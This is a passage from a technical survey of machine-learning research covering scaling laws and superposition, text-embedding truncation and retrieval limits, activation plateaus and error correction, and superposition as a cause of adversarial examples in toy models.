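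The formula also addresses a weakness of the original test. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so in a simple comparison, improvements that come from depth can appear to come from width. When Liu and colleagues fitted width and depth separately, they got exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Liu and Gore found that their formula fitted Pythia and the Chinchilla models, though they consider the Pythia evidence for width and depth less conclusive. They had six Pythia models from which to estimate a, b and L₀. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

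Even an exact 1/d law would not prove that interference causes it. If many neurons compute the same quantity with independent errors, averaging their outputs also makes the squared error fall in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, which applies when a network has many neurons per feature rather than too few. Liu and Gore use averaging to explain why loss falls with depth.

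The measurements also cover only the unembedding. Shi and colleagues point out that they can't identify the mechanism throughout the network, where the features are unknown and each layer computes new ones. Even in the unembedding, some overlap can be harmless. In some models, the token vectors have a component in the same direction. If that component is the same size in every vector, it adds the same number to every token's score, and softmax cancels it.

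### Later tests of the width rule

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) varied the width from 32 to 512 in a toy experiment and found an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. The paper treats this as consistent with the 1/d rule, but an exponent of 1.30 means that doubling the width removes 59 per cent of the loss, compared with 50 per cent under the 1/d rule.

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model that uses fixed random embeddings to predict each token from only the previous one. The model's excess loss depends on vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent as well as width, and the predicted curves closely match results on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. This supports the idea that limited width can produce a scaling law without any effect of training, but word frequencies play a larger role here than in Liu and Gore's account.

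*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compares 152 language model shapes across 12 parameter budgets. It measures overlap in the gradients of the whole network, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Between 10 and 50 million parameters, it identifies a region where both the loss and this overlap are low. This result extends the idea beyond the unembedding, but it is only a correlation.

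Its results on shape fit Liu and Gore's formula less well. The formula implies that the best ratio of width to depth is constant. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to d²ℓ, the best depth should then grow as the 0.33 power of the parameter count. The measured power was 0.46, which would make the best width grow more slowly than the best depth. The formula is meant for large, well-trained models, so the mismatch may occur only at small scale.

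### Scaling laws from intrinsic dimension

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the scaling law without reference to overlapping features. It assumes that a network maps its data to a set of intrinsic dimension m and uses its P parameters to divide this set into small regions.

If the set is a cube with sides of length 1, P equal regions have sides of length P^(−1/m). ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and a flat piece fits a smooth function with an error proportional to the square of the region's side. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the side, so

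loss above its minimum ∝ P^(−4/m).

Language models use cross-entropy loss, which gives the same exponent because it also grows with the square of a small error. Halving the side of every region divides the excess loss by 16 but multiplies the number of parameters by 2^m, which is about a million for m = 20.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 input features. The exponent closely matched 4 divided by the measured intrinsic dimension. The prediction fitted language models less well. An exponent of 0.076, the accepted value at the time, would require an intrinsic dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90, which predicts an exponent of at most 0.044. They regard the predicted exponent as a lower limit, since loss can fall faster if the function being learned has a simple structure. For example, if the function is a sum of separate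 parts, only the part with the highest dimension limits the exponent.

Different estimates of m lead to very different predictions. Mabrok's estimates for the last layer of six small models ranged from 11 to 17, which would give exponents of 0.23 to 0.36. The highest is close to the 0.34 reported for the Chinchilla models, but Sharma and Kaplan's estimate is far from it. The problems with estimating intrinsic dimension make this theory hard to test on language models.

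Later work also links the exponent to intrinsic dimension. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponents to this dimension when a network's limited resolution determines its loss. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/m for transformers, half of Sharma and Kaplan's value. It also reports that intrinsic dimension predicts how quickly loss falls with more training data in models trained on web text, database code and simple stories.

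Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory may be right at a different stage of training. Early on, when predictions are spread over many tokens, the exponents depend on the data. Later, when predictions are concentrated on a few tokens, they expect the exponents to be fixed.

### An experiment that would separate them

The cleanest test would vary the intrinsic dimension m of the data while keeping the frequencies of the features the same, and train models of several widths d on each dataset, with a fixed depth and ample data. The number of parameters would then grow roughly as d², so Sharma and Kaplan's exponent of 4/m for parameters becomes 8/m for width, which is 0.8 for m = 10 and 0.2 for m = 40. The interference theory predicts a width exponent near 1 in both cases. Because 4/m is only a lower limit, the target function would have to be complicated enough that the network could not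 exploit a simple structure.

The toy model shows why this condition matters. With 50 features active at a time, its data vary locally in about 50 ways, so the exponent 4/m would be about 0.08, yet the loss falls roughly as 1/d. The network only has to copy its input, which is an unusually simple function, so this result doesn't refute Sharma and Kaplan.

A second experiment could keep the width fixed and change the overlap between directions. If interference determines the loss, the loss should change by the amount predicted from the new overlaps. Shi and colleagues also call for tests of whether interference predicts loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth at a fixed number of parameters would be less informative, because Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss of the Chinchilla models by less than 5 per cent.

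### Less overlap with a mixture of experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each input. Features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere inside those experts. If each expert needs to store only a few features, the model might have a large capacity with little overlap between features.

In the extreme case, a model has a separate expert for every combination of features that can be active together. Each expert gives its own features perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere with each other. But with 100 features and at most five active at once, this would require about 75 million experts.

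Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested more realistic numbers in a version of the toy model with 100 equally important features. They compared an ordinary, or *dense*, network of width 20 with three mixtures of the same total width: 4 experts of width 5, of which the router selected 1; 10 of width 2, of which it selected 2; and 20 of width 1, of which it selected 5.

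They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension,

(1/k) Σ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/w,

where k is the number of experts selected, pₑ is expert e's average routing weight, w is the width of an expert, and ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of its feature directions. A fully stored feature has a length of about 1, so a value above 1 means that the experts store more features than they have dimensions. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose.

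Part of this fall may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues define the routing weights to add up to 1, then also divide by k. With k = 5, experts that each stored five features in one dimension would score 1, as if they had no superposition. The comparison between the dense network and the four experts avoids this problem because k is 1 in both.

The dense network also reconstructed its input better at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08 in loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Reducing overlap therefore came with higher loss when total width was equal. The dense network had one advantage in this comparison, because it used all 20 dimensions for every input while the four-expert model used only five. In smaller tests with equal active width, adding experts lowered the average loss but also added parameters.

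The experts were only slightly easier to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if it has little overlap with others, even if no single neuron represents it. They trained 100 models with ten experts of width 10 and found that 461 of the 1,000 experts had no monosemantic features and the average was 0.7 per expert. Setting the router's initial weights to give each expert its own group of features raised the average to 1.0. The monosemantic features were always important. When all features were equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition.

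Routing made some experts easier to label. In the models with the preset router, an expert with one clean feature handled 10 per cent of all inputs, 24 per cent of those that contained its feature, and every input in which only that feature was active. But an interpreter would still need to learn a separate set of directions for each expert.

In a real mixture-of-experts transformer, the experts usually replace only the MLPs, and they all read from and write to the same residual stream, so features can still interfere, whichever expert wrote them. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts to follow the same 1/d rule, mainly changing the constant for depth. If they are right, adding experts would not remove the need for a wide residual stream or for a way to interpret the overlapping features in it.

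## Shortening text embeddings, and what short ones cannot do

If width limits a language model's predictions, a narrower model should predict worse. But text embeddings, the single vectors that search systems store for whole passages, seem to have more coordinates than they need. Shortening them saves storage and search time, which both grow with the number of coordinates, d.

### Deleting half of the coordinates

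Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted random coordinates from the embeddings of six models. They tested the shortened embeddings on 14 retrieval datasets, where a query's embedding is used to find the right documents, and 12 classification datasets, where a simple classifier predicts a label from an embedding. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept with half of the coordinates deleted. The last column comes from a separate test, which deleted one coordinate at a time and used smaller versions of the retrieval datasets.

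| Model | Coordinates | Retrieval score kept (%) | Classification score kept (%) | Coordinates whose removal improved retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 30 |
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 77 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 65 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 27 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 30 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 65 |

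Only Contriever lost more than 10 per cent on retrieval. Which coordinates were deleted hardly mattered, since ten random choices gave similar scores, and so did deleting the last half.

Takeshita and colleagues tested three reasons why deleting coordinates might be harmless: the embeddings might crowd into a narrow cone, many coordinates might carry the same information, or the scores might depend mostly on a few outlier coordinates. To test the first two, they trained BERT and T5 to produce text embeddings and saved copies of the models during training. Training spread the embeddings out and made their coordinates less correlated, but halved embeddings still kept about the same share of the full embeddings' score. Deleting the outliers had no more effect than deleting other coordinates, except in E5-Mistral, where it slightly improved the scores.

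Their explanation is that many coordinates are harmful, so a random deletion removes harmful and useful ones together. The table gives this little support. Contriever has more than twice Sentence-T5's share of harmful coordinates but lost three times as much performance. Also, deleting any one of E5-large's coordinates changed its average classification score by less than 0.001, and with effects that small, many coordinates would look harmful by chance.

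A simpler explanation is that half of the coordinates are enough to estimate a cosine. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a random sample of the terms gives an estimate of the total, just as a poll estimates a vote. If the coordinates vary independently, keeping r of them changes the cosine between two unrelated texts by about

√(1/r − 1/d).

For d = 1,024, keeping 512 coordinates changes a cosine by 0.03, keeping 128 by 0.08 and keeping 8 by 0.35. Halving an embedding therefore reorders only documents whose scores were already within a few hundredths of each other. For d = 4,096, halving changes a cosine by 0.016, which is consistent with E5-Mistral's small loss.

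Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions from the final activations of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and from the rows of their unembeddings. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 71.8 to 70.9 per cent, while Llama's fell from 68.1 to about 58. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, both models fell from about 76 per cent to below 5.

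A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but a worked solution takes many, and one wrong token can ruin it. If each token had a 97 per cent chance of staying correct after the deletion, all the tokens in a 100-token solution would stay correct only about 5 per cent of the time. A model that never answered would score 50.07 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, because 50.07 per cent of its questions have no answer. Both models seemed to keep their scores on this test, but those scores were exactly 50.07.

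### Why classification needs so few coordinates

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened embeddings much further. They focused on models that take an instruction along with the text, such as "classify the sentiment of this review." Two of these models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost almost no classification accuracy when their embeddings were cut from about 4,000 coordinates to 8. With two coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024.

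Every model got steadily worse at retrieval as its embeddings shrank, with gte-Qwen2 losing about 1.5 points at 512 coordinates. On clustering, which groups texts by topic, gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points at 128 coordinates, while E5-large lost about 13. How far an embedding can be shortened without a large loss therefore depends on both the model and the task.

Four of the five classification datasets have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, and in principle one direction is enough to separate the two classes. The classifier also trains on the shortened embeddings, so it can give the remaining coordinates whatever weights work best. By contrast, a retrieval system compares embeddings by a fixed formula and has to separate the right document from every other one. Even so, the retrieval test was fairly easy, because it kept only about 250 difficult wrong documents per query instead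 of the whole collection.

The instruction given with a text also changes its embedding. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings. For gte-Qwen2, the estimate was 11 with instructions for clustering, 22 for classification and 32 for search queries. TwoNN has known errors, so the order of these estimates is more reliable than their values. The order suggests that the model discards distinctions that the instruction makes irrelevant.

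Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that the embeddings that tolerated shortening best were the most anisotropic. The apparent conflict with Takeshita and colleagues may come from the different study designs. Takeshita and colleagues compared stages of training at a single, mild level of shortening, with almost no loss at any stage. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared different tasks under much heavier cuts, where anisotropy could matter, although the tasks themselves might explain the difference in tolerance.

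### Putting the most useful information first

Some models learn to produce embeddings that users can shorten. *Matryoshka training*, named after Russian nesting dolls, adds up the training loss at several sizes:

Σ c_r × (loss using only the first r coordinates),

where r might be 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, and c_r is the weight given to each size. The first 64 coordinates count in every term, so training favours putting the most widely useful information there. According to *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026), the successive sizes also follow the levels of a hierarchy of concepts, even though nobody trained the models on one.

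Embeddings can be redundant without Matryoshka training. Tsukagoshi and Sasano got similar results whether they kept random coordinates or the first ones, so the robustness they found does not depend on the order of the coordinates. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders were usually slightly better until about 80 per cent of the coordinates were removed. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoders had a growing advantage. These were small models with modest training data, but eight larger public models showed a similar pattern.

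Storing each coordinate less precisely saves even more space. An embedding from gte-Qwen2 normally takes up 114,688 bits, 32 for each of its 3,584 coordinates. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) reduced both the number of coordinates and the bits per coordinate. With at most 0.01 per cent of the original storage, the model kept 99.5 per cent of its classification score but only 5.9 per cent of its retrieval score. With 1 per cent of the storage, it kept 96 per cent of its retrieval score.

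The smallest of these budgets is 11 bits, which allow at most 2,048 different embeddings. That is enough to sort reviews into positive and negative, but in a collection of a million documents, hundreds would have to share each embedding.

### Which sets of documents a search can return

Even with perfect precision, an embedding with few coordinates limits which documents a search can return together. Suppose four documents, A, B, C and D, have embeddings at the corners of a square, in that order around it. A query is a direction in the same plane, and the search returns the two documents with the highest dot products. A query pointing between A and B returns those two, and other queries return the other neighbouring pairs, but no query returns the opposite corners A and C, or B and D.

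No query returns A and C together. They are at opposite corners, so their vectors add up to zero, and so do those of B and D. For any query, the scores of A and C then have the same total as those of B and D, so A and C can't both score higher than B and D. Moving the points around the circle doesn't help, because the lines AC and BD still cross, and a similar argument applies to the crossing point. In three dimensions, the documents can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A query pointing at the middle of any edge then returns the two documents at that edge's ends, so all six pairs can be returned.

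It might seem that more documents would always require more coordinates, but four are enough to return any pair from a collection of any size. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes the underlying construction, which comes from David Gale's work on polytopes. Give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To return documents a and b, take the query's coordinates from the coefficients of the polynomial

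−(t − a)²(t − b)².

This polynomial differs from the score only by a constant that is the same for every document. The polynomial is zero for a and b and negative for all the others. According to *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), 2k coordinates are in general enough to return any k documents, even if all the vectors must have length 1.

However, the winning margin becomes extremely small. For pairs from 50,000 documents and vectors with five coordinates, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a general guarantee of a margin of about 10⁻²⁰. Rounding would erase this margin, because ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits.

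Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, therefore require every right document to score at least 2γ higher than every wrong one. All vectors have length 1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, with queries u and w that return them. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S. Query u scores i at least 2γ above j, and w does the opposite, so

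(u − w)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the documents' embeddings. The difference vᵢ − vⱼ has a length of at most 2, so u and w must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that the number of sets is at most

(1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical of real models, embeddings need at least 12 coordinates to return any possible pair from a million documents. They need at least 425 to return any set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000.

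The last two figures need a correction. Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible γ for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), however many coordinates there are. For k = 100 this is 0.05, so a γ of 0.1 is impossible. They also prove that reaching the best possible γ for n documents takes on the order of k log(n/k) coordinates, the same order as in compressed sensing, so the number of results matters far more than the size of the collection. For a million documents, this is about 900 coordinates for sets of 100 and 7,000 for sets of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

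### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues first tested the best case, treating the query and document vectors as free parameters with no text or model involved. They adjusted the vectors by gradient descent so that, for every pair of documents, some query would return exactly that pair. For each number of coordinates d, they added documents until this failed. Twelve coordinates were enough for 46 documents, and about 18 were enough for 100. A cubic curve fitted to these small tests predicts failure at about 4 million documents for d = 1,024 and 250 million for d = 4,096.

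This is a long extrapolation, and the failures depend partly on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues found that training with a different loss function succeeded with far fewer coordinates, so failure with one training method does not show that no solution exists with that number of coordinates.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists up to 50 things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries is a question of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and they always come from the same set of 46. Those 46 documents form 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of these pairs.

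The questions are trivial for a human, but leading embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates struggled to get even 20 per cent of the right documents into their top 100. When the test included only the 46 relevant documents, the best model placed fewer than 60 per cent of the right documents in its top two. Scores rose with the number of coordinates.

Other methods did much better. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, was nearly perfect, but its score on the small version fell by almost 90 per cent when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries together.

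### Geometry or training

The number of coordinates can't be the main reason for these failures. Twelve freely chosen coordinates are enough to represent every pair in the small version, yet models with hundreds of times as many could not solve it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses.

4,096 coordinates could be enough for the full dataset too, judging by the arithmetic of superposition. Suppose an encoder gave each of LIMIT's 1,850 items a random direction and embedded each person as the sum of the directions for the things they like. A query for one item would score about 1 on the right documents. With 50 items per document, the interference on a wrong document would typically be √(50/4,096), or about 0.11, and the largest value among 50,000 documents would be about 0.5, so the right documents would nearly always score higher than the wrong ones. With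 1,024 coordinates, the highest score for a wrong document would be close to 1, so this simple scheme would often fail.

Existing models have evidently not learned anything so orderly. When Weller and colleagues trained a model further on similar questions about other items, its top ten results still included less than 3 per cent of the right documents. The model learned the task only when it was trained on the test questions themselves.

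Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the effects of geometry from those of learning. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that would rank the right documents above all others. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors found at least 95 per cent of the right documents, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 coordinates. The models' own query embeddings rarely found more than half. The one clear exception was a dataset where a typical query has 529 right documents, which fits the theory that the geometric limit comes from large result sets.

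They then trained the encoders on 70 per cent of the queries. Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 per cent of the right documents for the remaining queries, although it had seen all of those documents during training. A model that stores a separate vector for each token, and so can match a query word to a single item in a list, found 99.8 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the document embeddings did not limit the models' performance. It is weaker evidence that a good query encoder exists, because Wikum and colleagues used the right answers to find each query vector. When document vectors are nearly perpendicular, adding the two right ones gives a query vector that ranks those documents first, but an encoder has to produce a suitable vector from the query's words alone.

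Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly but that is very hard to learn. Any learner that sees only averages over its training data needs exponentially many of those averages to beat guessing. The task is artificial, and an algorithm that examines individual examples can solve it quickly. The construction proves that good geometry doesn't guarantee that a task is easy to learn, but it doesn't prove that ordinary searches are this hard to learn. Wikum and colleagues cite two other 2026 replies to LIMIT, by Archish S and colleagues and by Zihao Wang and colleagues, which also found that geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT.

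### Stable averages and lost neighbours

A benchmark can miss a large loss of capacity because it tests so few of the possible result sets. QUEST, one of the datasets that Weller and colleagues discuss, has 325,000 documents and about 20 right answers per query. It tests 3,357 of the around 10⁹² possible sets of 20. Halving the number of dimensions in an embedding reduces the bound on the number of sets it can return to its square root. For γ = 0.1 and d = 1,024, the bound falls from about 10¹⁰⁶⁶ to 10⁵³³. This rules out almost every distinction that was possible before, but still leaves far more than any benchmark could check.

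Diminishing returns also appear when models train at different embedding sizes from the start. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 encoders, mostly at sizes from a quarter to 16 times their internal width. On searches similar to the training data, the loss fell towards a floor as a power of the embedding size d. For a version of BERT with 109 million parameters, the exponent was 2.08 on one test, so each doubling of d removed about three quarters of the loss above the floor. Larger models generally had lower floors. On some searches unlike the training data, larger embeddings made the results worse.

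Individual texts can lose many of their neighbours while the average score barely changes. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) shortened embeddings by keeping only the directions along which the embeddings varied most. They used 872 sentences from film reviews and MiniLM, a model whose embeddings have 384 coordinates. With 256 directions left, a sentence kept on average only 72 per cent of its ten nearest neighbours, and with 64 it kept 51 per cent.

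They also tested the same model on 300 searches for scientific papers. At 128 directions, 22 per cent of the nearest documents had changed, but the standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, had fallen by only 0.034. Most of the documents that moved were not correct answers in the benchmark. At 32 directions, half of the nearest documents had changed and ranking quality had fallen by 0.19.

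The losses were uneven and partly predictable. A text tended to keep its neighbours if most of its vector lay along the retained directions, or if its ten nearest neighbours were clearly closer than the next twenty. Texts with many near-ties lost more neighbours, as expected if shortening adds a small error to every cosine. In the searches for scientific papers, queries far from their nearest documents also lost more accuracy. This pattern did not clearly recur in a set of medical searches, where the queries varied less in their distance from the nearest documents.

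## Noise and adversarial changes to activations

A text embedding still works well after losing half of its coordinates at random, but it might fail after a change of the same size chosen to do damage. High dimensionality makes a readout robust to random changes, but it also makes a deliberately harmful change far more effective than a random one.

### Random and aimed pushes

Suppose a layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of a d-dimensional activation with a direction w of length 1. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the readout by w·v, which is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between v and w. For a random v, this cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, so at d = 4,096 a random vector of length 1 changes the readout by about 1/64. A vector of the same length along w changes it by 1, which is √d = 64 times as much.

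Both pushes change a typical coordinate by about 1/64. The aimed push has a much larger effect on the readout because all 4,096 of its coordinate changes raise it. In the random push, about half of the changes lower the readout and nearly cancel the rest.

If there were 196,608 readouts in random directions, one for each token in Solar Open 2's vocabulary, a random change of length 1 to the activation would move even the most affected readout by only about 0.07.

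This calculation applies to a single dot product and holds anywhere in the space, whether or not the model has been trained. A language model has many nonlinear layers after the push, and these could amplify or remove the change.

### Activation plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested how later layers respond to changes in an activation. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, moved in small steps along the straight line between the two activations, and ran the rest of the model from each point.

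One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The final activation of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed near either end of the line but jumped in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts *stable regions*. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which they interpret as movement within one region. This interpretation is less secure, because they plotted each curve relative to its own total change, so a straight line on the plot could represent a large or small change.

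They then tested OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. Either the models had developed more regions or the boundaries between existing regions had become more abrupt. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

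An *activation plateau* is the flat area around a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that plateaus in GPT-2 small were flatter around real activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance. The number of dimensions is the same in both cases, so the 1/√d effect can't explain the difference. Untrained models also lack stable regions, so models seem to learn plateaus.

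The direction of the change also mattered. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real activation towards another, the output changed fastest after a distance of about 21 on average, roughly halfway to the second activation. When they moved towards a random point, the output changed fastest at about 26.

The researchers also built artificial activations by summing directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. These had weaker plateaus than real activations, even when the researchers matched how often the dictionary entries were normally active and how similar their directions were. Real activations therefore have some structure that these combinations lack.

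### A test for error correction

Plateaus could help a model that uses superposition by keeping interference between features from building up across layers. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues argued that a network computing in superposition must remove this interference while preserving the features. Such a network should respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of features.

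In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each concept by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their 33 concepts included gender, wealth, verb tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.

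In their main experiments, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they recorded how far they had to rotate the activation before the effect passed a set threshold, first towards each direction alone and then towards mixtures of the two.

Let a and b be the two parts of a mixed push, each measured as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assumed that the mixture reaches the threshold when

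a^p + b^p = 1,

and found the exponent p that best fitted the measurements. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally sensitive, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one direction. For p = 2 this factor is 1, so the mixture has no disadvantage. It is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit.

The same formula extends to any number of features. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and sensitivity cᵢ, the response to a push v depends on

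Σ cᵢ|Wᵢ·v|^p.

With p = 2, this sum is a quadratic form, so it equals Σ λₖ(eₖ·v)² for some set of at most d perpendicular directions eₖ. The model's response then depends on only d sensitivities, however many features there are, so it can't single out more directions than the model's width. If the sensitivities λₖ are all equal, no direction is special. The toy models' three directions at 120 degrees are an example, because the squares of their dot products with any vector of length 1 add up to 1.5. An exponent above 2 removes the limit on how many directions the response can single out.

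The table shows the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
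| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

For the most informative control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed directions in the same way as the concept directions, but from randomly paired texts with no systematic difference in meaning. The exponent p for these directions was about 2, which suggests that the higher exponent for concepts comes from the concepts themselves and not from the general statistics of activations. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

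The result for concepts held in all six models, and it held when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text or the measure of the effect. The median exponent was always between 2.11 and 2.50. Janiak and colleagues found that Gemma was the exception, but they moved along straight lines between activations instead of rotating, and may have used a different version of the model.

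### How far the exponent supports error correction

An exponent of 2.3 is a small effect, because an equal mixture then needs a push only about 5 per cent longer. The true effect may be larger if the concept directions are only approximately right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a small network built to remove noise, whose features they knew. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result shows that the method can detect error correction, but not how large the exponent should be in a language model.

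The two-direction formula also leaves out every other feature. If a model with d = 4,096 had a million equally sensitive features in random directions, a push along one feature would overlap slightly with all the others. At p = 2.3, by a rough calculation, the others would together contribute about 80 times as much to the sum as the feature itself, so it would hardly stand out. For the features to stand out, the model would need a higher exponent or very unequal sensitivities. An exponent above 2 removes the strict limit of d directions, but 2.3 may not be high enough to allow far more than d.

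The experiment also tested only 33 concepts, far fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the models. It shows that models treat some meaningful directions differently from mixtures of them, but it doesn't show that they do this for more directions than they have dimensions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss other explanations for the plateaus, which might reflect a general robustness unrelated to interference. If real activations lie on a curved, low-dimensional set, the model might instead be moving disturbed activations back towards that set, without treating any fixed directions as special. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

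### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer, even though the right answer hasn't changed. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could be one cause. On ordinary inputs, most interference cancels, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many small overlaps push a readout in the same direction.

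The bound on overlaps gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the toy models, changing each input feature j by δⱼ changes the readout of feature i by

Σ δⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

If the whole change has length ε, its largest possible effect is ε times the length of the list of overlaps, (Wᵢ·W₁, Wᵢ·W₂, …). Without superposition, the only nonzero entry is feature i's dot product with itself, which is 1, so the largest effect is ε. With n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared length of this list averages at least n/d over the features, so the largest effect is typically about √(n/d) times ε or more. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2 times the effect without superposition. This calculation leaves out the bias and the ReLU, which suppress interference unless the total is too large.

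Shi and colleagues report that, as superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this experiment by training 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how sparse the features were. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the 2022 experiment, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. The one exception was a drop in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs, which appeared with the stronger changes used in their main experiment. They could not explain this drop.

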